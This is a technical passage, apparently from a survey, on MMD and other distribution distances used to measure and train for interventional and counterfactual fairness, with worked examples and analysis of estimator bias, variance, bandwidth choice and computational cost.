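Under do(A=0) the prediction is U, and under do(A=1) it is −U. The standard normal distribution is symmetric about zero, so the two predictions have the same distribution and the MMD is zero for every kernel. But someone with U = 2 gets a prediction of 2 in group 0 and −2 in group 1, because the model reverses the ranking by U in group 1. The predictor Ŷ = X − A gives each person the same prediction in both groups. It produces the same two distributions as the first model, so MMD does not distinguish between them.

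The prediction loss usually penalizes upside-down predictions. If the true outcome is U, these predictions have an average squared error of 4 in group 1, compared with 1 for a model that predicts 0 for everyone. Ordinary training would therefore avoid this particular predictor.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a yes-or-no version. One fair coin determines a person's group, another determines their background factor, and the outcome is yes if the coins differ. Half of each group gets a yes, but everyone's outcome would be reversed in the other group. Their analysis also shows that, in general, equal rates are weak evidence about how many people would get a yes in one group but a no in the other. If half of each group gets a yes, the share of such people could be anything from 0 to 100%. If only 10% of each group gets a yes, the share is at most 20%,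 because at most 10% of people could get a yes only in the first group and at most 10% only in the second.

The loss and the fairness constraint can also together produce a questionable model. Rychener and colleagues describe an employer that sets salaries by predicted skill. For candidates up to age 40, skill equals their college grade. For older candidates, it equals their work experience, which is not an input to the model. Grades and experience are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither is related to age. The most accurate model predicts the grade for younger candidates and 0.5 for every older one, which violates demographic parity because only the younger group's predictions vary.

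The most accurate model that satisfies demographic parity uses the grade for everybody. If the two age groups are equally large, it predicts 0.25 plus half the grade. An older candidate's salary then depends on a number unrelated to their skill, which Rychener and colleagues compare to winning a lottery. A test of individual treatment would not detect this, because each candidate would get the same prediction in either age group.

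### The reply that fairness here concerns groups

One possible reply to the sign-flip example is that MMD works as intended. Interventional fairness compares two hypothetical populations, and in the example both receive the same distribution of predictions. Quinzan and colleagues say that interventions capture "population level" properties. To object that individuals change places, one has to know which prediction under do(A=0) and which under do(A=1) belong to the same person, and no dataset contains such pairs.

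This is a good defence of MMD as a measure of interventional fairness, but it doesn't establish whether interventional fairness is enough, because a hospital or a school may have duties to each person as well as to the group.

Comparing people within narrower groups is a compromise. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider students whose coursework depends on their gender, their ability and chance. If the counterfactual student has the same ability but chance is drawn again, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. In the sign-flip example, U corresponds to ability. Among people with U = 2, the predictions are 2 in one group and −2 in the other, so the MMD with γ = 1 is almost at its maximum of 1.41.

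But this requires knowing each person's ability. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that a known formula gives it from the features and the sensitive attribute. They sort people into narrow bands of ability and, within each band, give the same adjusted prediction to people with the same rank in their own group. They measure the remaining unfairness with a Wasserstein distance and prove that, with n people, it shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3). Narrower bands make the comparison more exact but leave fewer people in each.

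### Kernel penalties for individual treatment

Other researchers have tried to build individual treatment into a kernel penalty by aiming for counterfactual invariance. Quinzan and colleagues define this to mean that, among people with the same observed features, the predictions would have the same distribution whichever value A had taken. If the set of features is empty, the condition reduces to interventional fairness without admissible attributes.

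Nobody can observe what a model would have predicted if a sensitive attribute, such as the genre of a reviewed film, had been different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) therefore derives conditions that any invariant predictor, meaning one whose predictions would not change with the attribute, must satisfy in ordinary data. The predictions must be independent of the attribute, in some cases only among people or texts with the same true outcome. Training then enforces the condition with an MMD penalty. But a predictor can satisfy the condition without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a person's outcome would stay the same if the attribute changed.

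Quinzan and colleagues use a condition strong enough to imply invariance. The predictions must be independent of A and the other features jointly, given the variables in an adjustment set. Their penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), measures violations of this condition. For each value of the adjustment variables, it is an MMD, the distance between the mean embeddings of two joint distributions of the predictions and features, the actual one and the one they would have if the predictions were independent of the features.

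The theorem assumes that the causal graph is known and that each feature's background factor can be worked out from the feature and its causes, as with U = X − A. Under these assumptions, an HSCIC of zero implies counterfactual invariance in the paper's sense. The negative result of Fawkes and Evans does not apply because the theorem assumes more about the causal model.

However, the condition is extremely strict. Suppose the model computes its prediction from A, some features L and the adjustment variables. Once the adjustment variables are known, only A and L can change the prediction, and a function of A and L is independent of them only if it is constant. So at an HSCIC of zero, the prediction cannot depend on A or L. In the first worked example there is nothing to adjust for, so only a constant predictor passes. Even Ŷ = X − A fails, although it treats everyone identically in both groups.

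The experiments fit this analysis. Quinzan and colleagues used census data, with gender and age as the sensitive attributes A and income as the outcome. When they increased the penalty weight until the predictions were almost invariant, accuracy was about the same as for a model that used only features that A does not affect. The penalty is more useful at moderate weights, where it offers compromises between accuracy and invariance that dropping features does not. Because the true counterfactuals are unknown, they measured invariance by varying A for each person in an estimated causal model, computing the variance of that person's predictions, and averaging over people. For the sign-flip predictor, this average is 1 if A is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

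Including HSCIC also made training between 2 and several hundred times slower. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes CIRCE, a kernel penalty that needs less computation. On synthetic data, the two penalties offered similar compromises when the attribute to be ignored had many dimensions. In another series of tests, HSCIC got worse as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20.

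A further theorem by Fawkes and Evans suggests that the difficulty comes from the goal itself. If all variables are discrete, then in almost every causal model the only predictors that never change with A are those that use only variables A does not affect. If A affects every feature, only constant predictors remain. The continuous worked example avoids this restriction because subtracting A from X recovers U exactly.

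### Other distances between distributions

MMD has many competitors as a measure of group differences. Three of them can be built from the gap in selection rates, |P(S > τ) − P(T > τ)|, at each cut-off τ:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any cut-off.
- The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps over all cut-offs, as an integral. For scores between 0 and 1, it is the average gap.
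- The energy distance is twice the integral of the squared gaps.

Total variation is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event, including events that no single cut-off could define. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(P's density / Q's density) over predictions from P. Swapping P and Q can change its value.

The table applies these measures to four pairs of distributions. The third pair is the cut-off example, and the last row shows a kernel measure explained below.

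| Measure | N(0,1) and N(1,1) | N(0,1) and N(0,4) | Points 0.02 apart | Points 10 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | 0.32 or 0.81 | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Energy distance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 20 |
| MMD, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
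| Cauchy–Schwarz, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.0004 | 100 |

In the third column, only Kolmogorov–Smirnov, total variation and KL are large for the cut-off example. These three have identical values in the last two columns because they do not depend on how far apart the predictions are. They would not change if a model reduced the distance between two groups' predictions from 10 to 0.02. The other measures would fall, but they are small whenever the predictions are close, even if a cut-off separates them. No measure that shrinks steadily as the predictions approach each other can also guarantee equal selection at every cut-off.

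To be useful in training, a measure also needs a reliable estimate from samples and a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each prediction. The table below compares the candidates on these points for a single numerical score. The error is the typical difference between the estimate and the true value with n predictions from each distribution. The Sinkhorn distance and HSIC are explained after the table.

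| Measure | What it detects | If the distributions do not overlap | Error of the estimate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Means only | Finite | About 1/√n | Yes |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Any difference | At most 1 | About 1/√n | Zero almost everywhere |
| Total variation | Any difference | Always 1 | No reliable estimate from raw samples | None from raw samples |
| KL divergence | Any difference | Infinite | Can shrink arbitrarily slowly | Only with a model of the densities |
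| Wasserstein | Any difference | Finite, grows with distance | About 1/√n | Yes, except at ties |
| Sinkhorn | Any difference, after a correction | Finite, grows with distance | About 1/√n | Yes, smooth |
| Energy distance | Any difference | Finite, grows with distance | About 1/√n | Yes, except at ties |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Any difference | At most √2 | About 1/√n | Yes, but tiny at long range |
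| HSIC | Any dependence on A, with characteristic kernels | Finite | About 1/√n | Yes |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, Gaussian kernel | Any difference | Finite, grows with distance | About 1/√n | Yes |

Total variation can't be estimated directly from samples of a continuous score, because two samples almost never share a value. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) points out that the samples then look completely separate even if they come from the same distribution. Total variation and the KL divergence both require estimating the densities first. Sriperumbudur and colleagues recall that a standard estimator of KL can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easy to estimate but hard to train on, because the estimate does not change when one prediction moves slightly without passing another, so the gradient is zero.

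#### Wasserstein and Sinkhorn distances

For single scores, the Wasserstein distance is a strong alternative to MMD. It requires no choice of bandwidth, and with equal sample sizes it can be computed by sorting both sets of predictions, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. MMD has a clear statistical advantage only when each prediction consists of many numbers. In d dimensions, for d above 2, the error of the estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it in 10 dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. The rate for MMD does not depend on the dimension. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, also notes that the Wasserstein distance needs larger samples in high dimensions. MMD's advantage matters for methods that compare a neural network's internal representations, but much less for a credit score.

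Points in several dimensions can't be sorted, so computing the Wasserstein distance requires finding the plan that moves one set of points onto the other with the least total movement. The Sinkhorn distance adds a term that encourages spreading each point's mass over several destinations. This makes the problem faster to solve and the distance smooth, so its gradients change without jumps. The extra term also makes the distance between a distribution and itself nonzero. The usual correction subtracts half of each distribution's distance from itself. The corrected distance is close to the Wasserstein distance when the extra term is weak and approaches half the energy distance when the term is very strong.

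#### The energy distance is an MMD

Energy distance can also be written with expected distances in place of similarities:

2E|S − T| − E|S − S′| − E|T − T′|

Sejdinovic and colleagues showed in 2013 that the energy distance is twice a squared MMD with the kernel (|y| + |y′| − |y − y′|)/2. One can check this by substituting the kernel into the MMD formula with three expected similarities. The choice between MMD and the energy distance is therefore only a choice of kernel.

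This kernel has two advantages over the Gaussian for fairness. First, it has no bandwidth, and converting grades from a 20-point scale to a 100-point scale multiplies every energy distance by five, so the ranking of models stays the same. Second, the energy distance is easy to explain as a total of squared gaps in selection rates. Rychener and colleagues recommend it, along with other squared MMDs, because their gradients can be estimated without bias from small batches of data, as discussed in the section on training.

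#### HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. It is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of Ŷ and A and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. If A has two values and a share p of people have A=1, it works out as

HSIC = c · p²(1−p)² · MMD²

where MMD compares the predictions of the two groups and c depends only on the kernel for A. For two groups, HSIC is therefore the same penalty as the squared MMD with a different weight. The weight is about eight times smaller if one group makes up 10% of the data than if the groups are equal, so a value of λ that works for one dataset may be too weak for another.

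HSIC is more useful when A has many values, such as age in years, because it doesn't require comparing each pair of values separately. It usually measures dependence in the observed data, so it targets demographic parity. One could adapt it to interventional fairness by drawing values of A at random and simulating the predictions under each intervention.

#### The Cauchy–Schwarz regulariser

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty built from the same three expected similarities as MMD, but with logarithms:

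log E[k(S,S′)] + log E[k(T,T′)] − 2 log E[k(S,T)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence equals −2 times the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between the two mean embeddings. It depends only on that angle, whereas MMD is the distance between the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty gives a tighter bound than KL, because for normal distributions the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the densities never exceeds the KL divergence. This is a disadvantage for fairness, because KL can be larger even when the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is small, whereas a small KL forces the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence to be small too. For normal distributions with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 10, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 1.6, while KL is 1.8 in one direction and 47 in the other.

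They also count it as an advantage that the angle ignores the lengths of the embeddings, which reduces the effect of differences in scale. But a difference in spread can be a real source of unfairness, as in the earlier example with N(0,1) and N(0,4).

A better argument for the penalty is that it keeps growing with the gap between groups, which matters when a model starts out very unfair. For two points a distance d apart, the penalty equals d²/γ², while the squared MMD levels off at 2. At d = 10 with γ = 1, the gradient of the squared MMD is about 4 × 10⁻²¹, too small to move the model. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) discusses similar saturation in a distance based on how well a classifier can tell two groups apart, and suggests rescaling the data to reduce it. For MMD, a wider bandwidth or the energy-distance kernel also reduces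 saturation.

Liu and colleagues compare their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with MMD and HSIC, but they vary more than the distance. They apply MMD to the network's internal representations and the other two penalties to its predictions. With two groups, HSIC and squared MMD would be proportional if both used the predictions and the same kernel, so any difference between their results must come from where and how strongly each penalty was applied.

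## How accurately can MMD be estimated from samples?

The squared MMD combines three expected similarities, and computing them exactly requires knowing the distributions P and Q. In practice we have only predictions s₁, …, s_m from P and t₁, …, t_n from Q. These may be a model's outputs for two observed groups, or for people simulated under two interventions with a fitted causal model. We assume that all the predictions are independent draws.

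### The biased and unbiased estimators

The obvious estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

(1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(sᵢ,sⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(tᵢ,tⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(sᵢ,tⱼ)

This estimator is biased because its first two sums include the similarity of each prediction to itself. With a Gaussian kernel that similarity is always 1, whereas E[k(S,S′)] is the expected similarity of two separate predictions. The unbiased estimator omits the i = j terms from those sums and divides them by m(m−1) and n(n−1) instead. Zuo and colleagues define their measure of unfairness with the biased formula, and Chikahara's penalty also includes the self-similarities.

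The size of the bias follows from counting. Of the m² pairs in the first sum, m have a similarity of exactly 1, and the other m(m−1) have an expected similarity of E[k(S,S′)]. Their average therefore exceeds E[k(S,S′)] by (1 − E[k(S,S′)])/m. The same happens in the second sum, and the third is correct on average, so

bias = (1 − E[k(S,S′)])/m + (1 − E[k(T,T′)])/n

Zuo and colleagues test their models on school grades with 19 predictions for girls and 20 for boys. If predictions in both groups follow the standard normal distribution and γ = 1, the expected similarity is 0.577 and the bias is 0.423 × (1/19 + 1/20), or about 0.043. A perfectly fair model would therefore score 0.043 on average, which is the true squared MMD for a shift of about half a standard deviation between the groups. A shift of one standard deviation has a true value of 0.177 but would score 0.220 on average.

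Zuo and colleagues warn that their measure may be inaccurate on such a small test set, and they also report results on the training data. The bias in this example would be only 0.003 with the 316 simulated predictions per intervention that they train on. They average their results over 20 runs with different random seeds, which reduces noise but not bias.

The bias also depends on how much a model's predictions vary. It is zero if the model gives everyone the same prediction, because every similarity is then 1. With 19 predictions from one group and 20 from the other, it rises to 0.068 if the predictions have a standard deviation of 2. A comparison on a small test set therefore favours models whose predictions vary little, even when all the models are equally fair.

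Taking the square root makes the bias worse. A squared MMD of 0.043 corresponds to an MMD of 0.21, which is half the true MMD of the one-point shift. Gretton and colleagues show that when the distributions are equal, the bias of the unsquared MMD shrinks only as 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduces it by only 90%.

The unbiased estimator can be negative. Suppose both samples consist of the predictions 0 and 2. The biased estimate is 0, as expected for identical samples. The unbiased estimate with γ = 1 is exp(−2) − 1, or −0.86, because it leaves out each prediction's match with itself within a sample but counts the matches between the samples. Negative estimates balance the overestimates from other samples, so replacing them with zero before averaging brings back an upward bias.

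### How fast the error shrinks

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, give a compact formula for the variance of a nearly identical unbiased estimator. Let w(y) = E[k(S,y)] − E[k(T,y)], which is the witness function before scaling. With n predictions in each sample, the variance is

(4/n) · [Var w(S) + Var w(T)] + 2c/(n(n−1))

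where c depends on the kernel and on how much the predictions vary. If P and Q are the same, w is zero everywhere and only the second term remains. The typical error then shrinks as 1/n. If P and Q differ, the first term usually dominates in large samples, and the error shrinks as 1/√n.

Here are the figures for standard normal predictions with γ = 1. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate.

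| Predictions per group | Bias of the biased estimator, no gap | Typical error, no gap | Typical error, one-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.0085 | 0.0077 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.00085 | 0.00077 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.005 |

With 20 predictions per group, the estimate for the one-point shift is 0.177, give or take 0.12, so the sample is large enough to suggest a gap but too small to measure its size accurately. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) shows how to estimate the variance from the same sample, so auditors can report a margin of error.

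When the groups have different sizes, the smaller one limits the accuracy. With 100 predictions from the minority and 10,000 from the majority, the typical error for the one-point shift is 0.038. It rises to 0.053 if we keep only 100 of the majority's predictions. Wei and colleagues criticise earlier methods for discarding data in this way to make the samples equal.

These figures depend on the distributions, but Gretton and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for any distributions if the kernel's values lie between 0 and a known maximum. With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 predictions per group, the biased estimate of the unsquared MMD is within 0.25 of the true value at least 95% of the time. This bound is very loose, since the typical error for the one-point shift is about 0.02.

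### Telling a gap from noise

An MMD estimate of 0.05 could come from a small real gap or from chance. A permutation test distinguishes the two by comparing the estimate with those that would arise if the group labels had no relation to the predictions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. The test pools and shuffles all m + n predictions, treats the first m as a new sample from P and the rest as a new sample from Q, and computes the estimate again. After many shuffles, it rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions if the original estimate exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

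If P and Q are the same, a shuffled estimate has the same distribution as the original, so the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. The choice between the biased and unbiased estimators makes hardly any difference, because the shuffled values have about the same bias as the original.

For the one-point shift with 20 predictions per group, the test rejects when the unbiased estimate exceeds about 0.08. The true value is 0.177 and the typical error is 0.12, so the test's power, its probability of detecting a real difference, is a little over three quarters. Gretton and colleagues also derive a threshold that needs no shuffling and holds for any distributions. With 20 predictions per group, this threshold is an unsquared MMD of 1.09, more than twice the true value for this shift, so a test using it would almost never detect the shift.

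Even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 predictions per group, the threshold falls to about 0.00015, and the test detects a shift of 0.03 standard deviations half of the time. The test can also miss a gap because there is too little data. It would need more than 5,000 predictions per group to detect the difference between the mirror-image distributions from the earlier sections half of the time.

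No test can rule out every kind of difference at a fixed sample size. To prove this, Gretton and colleagues draw m² values from P and let Q choose among them at random. More than 60% of the time, a sample of m predictions from Q contains no repeats and is then indistinguishable from a sample from P, even though Q can produce only a finite list of values and P may be continuous. Passing a test in a fairness audit is therefore evidence only against the kinds of difference that the test could have detected.

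The test also treats the predictions as given. If they come from a simulation, shuffling accounts for the randomness of the draws but not for errors in the causal model that produced them.

### What "independent of dimension" covers

The error bound that Gretton and colleagues prove depends on the sample sizes and the kernel's maximum value, but not on the number of dimensions, so people often describe MMD as well suited to high-dimensional data. Reddi and colleagues argue that this confuses estimating the MMD with detecting that it is not zero. The estimation error does not grow with the dimension, but the MMD itself can shrink, and then the same error may hide it.

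Take two normal distributions in d dimensions that differ by one standard deviation along a single coordinate. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 for every d, so by that standard the problem is equally hard in every dimension. The squared MMD is

2 · (γ²/(γ²+2))^(d/2) · (1 − exp(−1/(2(γ²+2))))

The squared MMD is 0.177 with d = 1 and γ = 1. If γ stays at 1, it falls to 0.0013 in 10 dimensions and to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ in 100. The typical distance between points grows in proportion to √d, and increasing γ at the same rate greatly slows this decline. With γ = √(2d), the squared MMD is 0.028 in 10 dimensions and 0.003 in 100.

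The noise also shrinks as the dimension grows, but more slowly than the squared MMD. With 20 points per group, the squared MMD is about 4 times the standard deviation of the noise in one dimension, 2 times in 10 dimensions, and 0.7 times in 100. Reddi and colleagues simulated this kind of shift and found that power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried.

Some earlier experiments seemed to show that power barely falls as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues point out that one of them shifted every coordinate, so the total difference between the distributions grew with the dimension. This problem matters for a network's internal representations, which may have hundreds of dimensions, but not for a single predicted score.

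### Choosing the bandwidth

γ is commonly set to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample, a choice known as the median heuristic. For standard normal predictions, this gives about 0.95. Gretton and colleagues present it as a compromise between very small and very large bandwidths, since the MMD goes to zero at both extremes.

The next table shows how detectable two gaps are at different bandwidths, with 20 predictions per group. Each entry is the true squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of the estimates after shuffling. The permutation test starts to reject at a ratio of about 2.

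| Pair of distributions | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(1,1) | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| N(0,1) and N(0,4) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The narrow bandwidth hides both gaps because few predictions lie within 0.1 of each other, so the estimate depends on a small number of close pairs. At γ = 0.01 the biased estimator is almost useless. It averages 0.099 with no gap and 0.102 with a one-point shift, because nearly all of its value comes from comparing each prediction with itself.

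The wide bandwidth makes the difference in spread hard to detect, but not the shift in the mean. At γ = 10 the squared MMD for the shift is only 0.01, but the noise is even smaller, so a test detects the shift easily. The influence of a training penalty, however, depends on the size of the MMD relative to the prediction loss. At γ = 100 the shift gives a squared MMD of only 0.0001, so the penalty would have almost no influence unless λ were very large.

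The median heuristic gives a bandwidth close to 1 in this example, which works well for both gaps, but it isn't guaranteed to work well in general. Reddi and colleagues found that it gave the highest power for normal distributions that differed in their means. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, exp(−|y−y′|/γ), larger bandwidths did better in high dimensions. In the earlier tests on music and audio embeddings, by contrast, the median bandwidth was too wide to detect a rotation.

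Using several bandwidths reduces the risk of a bad choice. A sum of kernels is also a kernel, and its squared MMD is the sum of the separate squared MMDs, so a difference that shows at any of the bandwidths adds to the total. Chikahara uses six Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the median heuristic. If the median is 1, the three narrowest would contribute 86% of the total for the one-point shift, so the wide kernels do little harm here but also add little. None of the six is much narrower than the median.

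Another approach is to choose the kernel that makes a test most powerful. For samples of size n, Deka and Sutherland give the approximation

power ≈ Φ((MMD² − c_α/n)/√V)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, c_α/n is the rejection threshold, and V is the variance of the estimate. In large samples, the ratio MMD²/√V matters most. One therefore estimates this ratio for each candidate kernel on part of the data, picks the kernel with the highest value, and runs the test on the rest. The split is necessary because a kernel chosen to separate two particular samples would exaggerate the difference between them. The median heuristic avoids this problem in a permutation test, because shuffling the labels does not change the median of the pooled sample.

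An auditor looking for unfairness has good reason to choose the most powerful kernel. But MMD values for different models are comparable only if they are computed with the same kernel and bandwidth. Papers can also define bandwidth differently. Zuo and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−(y−y′)²/σ) and call σ the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 1 in their notation is γ = 0.71 here.

### The cost of computing it

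Both estimators compare every prediction with every other. With 10,000 predictions per group, that takes about 200 million kernel evaluations, and doubling the data quadruples that number. This is manageable for a single audit but slow if a training algorithm repeats it thousands of times.

Gretton and colleagues propose an estimator whose cost grows only linearly. It takes two predictions from each sample, s₁ and s₂ from P and t₁ and t₂ from Q, and computes

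k(s₁,s₂) + k(t₁,t₂) − k(s₁,t₂) − k(s₂,t₁)

This is an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD from four predictions. The estimator repeats the calculation on each new set of four, using each prediction only once, and averages the results. It can process a stream of data without storing it.

As a compromise, the block estimator divides the data into blocks, computes the full unbiased estimate within each block, and averages the results. The average of many blocks approximately follows a normal distribution, so a simple formula gives the test threshold without shuffling. Deka and Sutherland use this formula when they train their representations to hide a sensitive attribute. They first tried to minimise the power of a permutation test, but training could rarely reduce the power below about 0.5, because the threshold and the MMD estimate came from the same sample and moved together. The block test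 avoids this problem, although it is less powerful than the full test on the same data.

Random Fourier features take a different route, replacing the Gaussian kernel's infinitely many features with D random ones. One draws frequencies ω₁, …, ω_D from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/γ, and phases b₁, …, b_D evenly between 0 and 2π. The approximate feature vector of a prediction y is

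√(2/D) · (cos(ω₁y + b₁), …, cos(ω_D y + b_D))

The inner product of two such vectors equals the Gaussian kernel on average over the random draws. The MMD estimate is the distance between the two groups' average feature vectors. This method is a sampled version of the frequency formula for MMD. The amount of computation is proportional to D times the number of predictions.

Chikahara uses D = 128 features, so the typical error in any one similarity is at most 1/√D, or about 0.09. The error in the squared MMD is smaller because it averages over many similarities. For the one-point shift with γ = 1, its standard deviation is 0.017, a tenth of the true value. Halving this error takes four times as many features. If P and Q are identical, the approximation doesn't create a gap between them, because each cosine has the same average under both.

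Chikahara's formula omits the factor √(2/D), and this omission makes the squared distance 64 times larger when D = 128. Models keep the same fairness ranking, but the change acts like a larger penalty weight λ, so values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable.

Here is how the methods compare with 10,000 predictions per group and γ = 1:

| Method | Evaluations of the kernel or cosine | Typical error, no gap | Typical error, one-point shift |
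|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 200 million | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Blocks of 100 | 2 million | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| Linear time | 20,000 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 128 random features | 2.6 million | 0.0001 | 0.018 |

When the gap is large, the linear-time estimator is less than twice as noisy as the full estimator and takes a ten-thousandth of the computation. But its error is 100 times the full estimator's when the gap is close to zero. Random features are least accurate for large gaps, which are easy to notice anyway, and nearly as accurate as the full estimator for small ones. This makes them a good fit for a fairness penalty, which is meant to bring the gap close to zero.

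However, a fixed set of 128 random features compares only 128 averages. The approximate kernel is therefore not characteristic, so in theory two different distributions could have a distance of zero. Drawing new frequencies from time to time prevents a model from exploiting this.

When each prediction is a single score, the energy distance makes these approximations unnecessary, because it can be calculated exactly for two samples by sorting them. This gives the biased estimate, but sorting 20,000 predictions takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for 200 million kernel evaluations.

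### Text and images

Some models produce images or text instead of a score. The formulas stay the same, but the kernel has to measure similarity in a way that matters to people. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares two images point by point. Wei and colleagues note that this works reasonably well for simple, aligned images such as handwritten digits. For natural photographs, it would need an enormous sample to detect a change in what the pictures show, such as an image generator depicting women as nurses more often than men, because two photographs of nurses could differ in almost every pixel.

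The usual solution is a deep kernel, which applies a Gaussian kernel to features that a neural network computes from the output. Deka and Sutherland use one on learned features of people, and this also works for text if the network turns each passage into a vector. Gretton and colleagues mention kernels that compare strings directly.

A deep kernel can detect only the differences between inputs that its network preserves. If the network gives a polite reply and a curt one the same vector, the MMD between them is zero, even though the Gaussian kernel is characteristic for the vectors. The vectors also tend to have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss of power that Reddi and colleagues describe applies. Training the network to maximise the test's power can help with both problems, but it requires examples of the differences that matter.

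## Why can MMD not be computed exactly for a neural network, and how does simulation replace it?

The estimators in the previous section start from samples of predictions under do(A=0) and do(A=1). Ordinary data contain no such samples, because nobody has intervened on people's sex or race. Zuo and colleagues therefore begin with a formula for the distribution of the predictions under an intervention. If there are no admissible attributes, and X stands for all the features except A, the formula is

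p(ŷ | do(A=a)) = ∫ p(ŷ | x, a) p(x | do(A=a)) dx

Here p(x | do(A=a)) is the distribution of features people would have if everyone had A=a, and p(ŷ | x, a) describes what the model predicts for someone with features x. The integral averages the model's output over these people.

Zuo and colleagues call the MMD between two such distributions "intractable", meaning that no formula gives its exact value. If we know the distribution of the features, we can still approximate the MMD as closely as we like by random sampling.

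### Why there is no exact formula

Chikahara trains small networks with 32 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If all 32 units are in one layer, the boundary at which each unit switches on divides the input space in two, and the network is a linear function within each region between boundaries. With one input there are at most 33 regions, but with ten inputs there can be about 108 million. Calculating the expected similarity of two predictions exactly would require a separate integral for every pair of regions. Even the probability that a normally distributed input lands in a particular region usually has no closed form.

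The factor p(ŷ | x, a) causes a different problem. Most networks are deterministic, so they return a single number for each input, and a distribution concentrated on a single number has no density. This would matter for the KL divergence, which compares densities, but MMD needs only average similarities. We can write these as averages over people's features:

E[k(S,T)] = E[k(h(X₀,0), h(X₁,1))]

where X₀ and X₁ are independent draws of the features under do(A=0) and do(A=1). The other two expected similarities have the same form. If the network is probabilistic, one also draws its random noise, which Chikahara includes as an extra input to h.

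That leaves the distribution of the features, p(x | do(A=a)), which we have to infer from data and a causal graph. More computing power cannot correct a mistake in that inference.

### Models with an exact answer

If there are only a few discrete features, we can list every combination of their values. Ten yes-or-no features, for example, have 1,024 combinations. We can run each combination through the network and weight the resulting prediction by the combination's probability under the intervention, which turns the expected similarities into finite sums. With 30 such features, there are more than a billion combinations, and the sums run over pairs of them.

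Linear models with normally distributed noise also have an exact answer. In an example from Perković (2019), *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, a cause affects the outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, so the total effect is the direct coefficient plus the product of the two coefficients along the indirect route. For a predictor Ŷ = wX + vA and a feature X = δA + U, with U standard normal, this gives two normal distributions with variance w² whose means differ by v + wδ. The formula for normal distributions in the section on the definition of MMD then gives the exact MMD.

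For yes-or-no predictions, the squared MMD is the squared difference in acceptance rates times a constant, so we can compute it exactly if we know the two rates. But with a neural network, each rate is an average over people's features, and calculating that average usually takes simulation too.

### What data can reveal about the graph

We cannot tell from a correlation alone which of two variables causes the other. A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose that talent and coaching are unrelated in the population, but that among people with the same test score, those with less coaching tend to have more talent. This pattern suggests that talent and coaching both affect the score. If the score affected either of them instead, talent and coaching would normally be related in the population.

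Causal discovery algorithms search data for such patterns. They can usually determine the direction of only some edges, so the result is a partially known causal graph, which represents all the fully directed graphs that fit the data equally well. Background knowledge can supply more directions. For their data on school pupils, Zuo and colleagues specify that age affects which school a pupil attends and whether the pupil gets extra support, and that no other variable in the data affects sex. Each newly directed edge can determine the direction of others, because a causal graph cannot contain a cycle and some directions would imply patterns that the data do not show.

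Zuo and colleagues leave the pupils' grades out of the graph because the model's prediction depends only on the features. The prediction does not exist when the algorithm learns the graph, so they add it afterwards. They prove that adding it never determines the direction of an edge between two features, so the enlarged graph represents the same knowledge as before.

### Simulating people under an intervention

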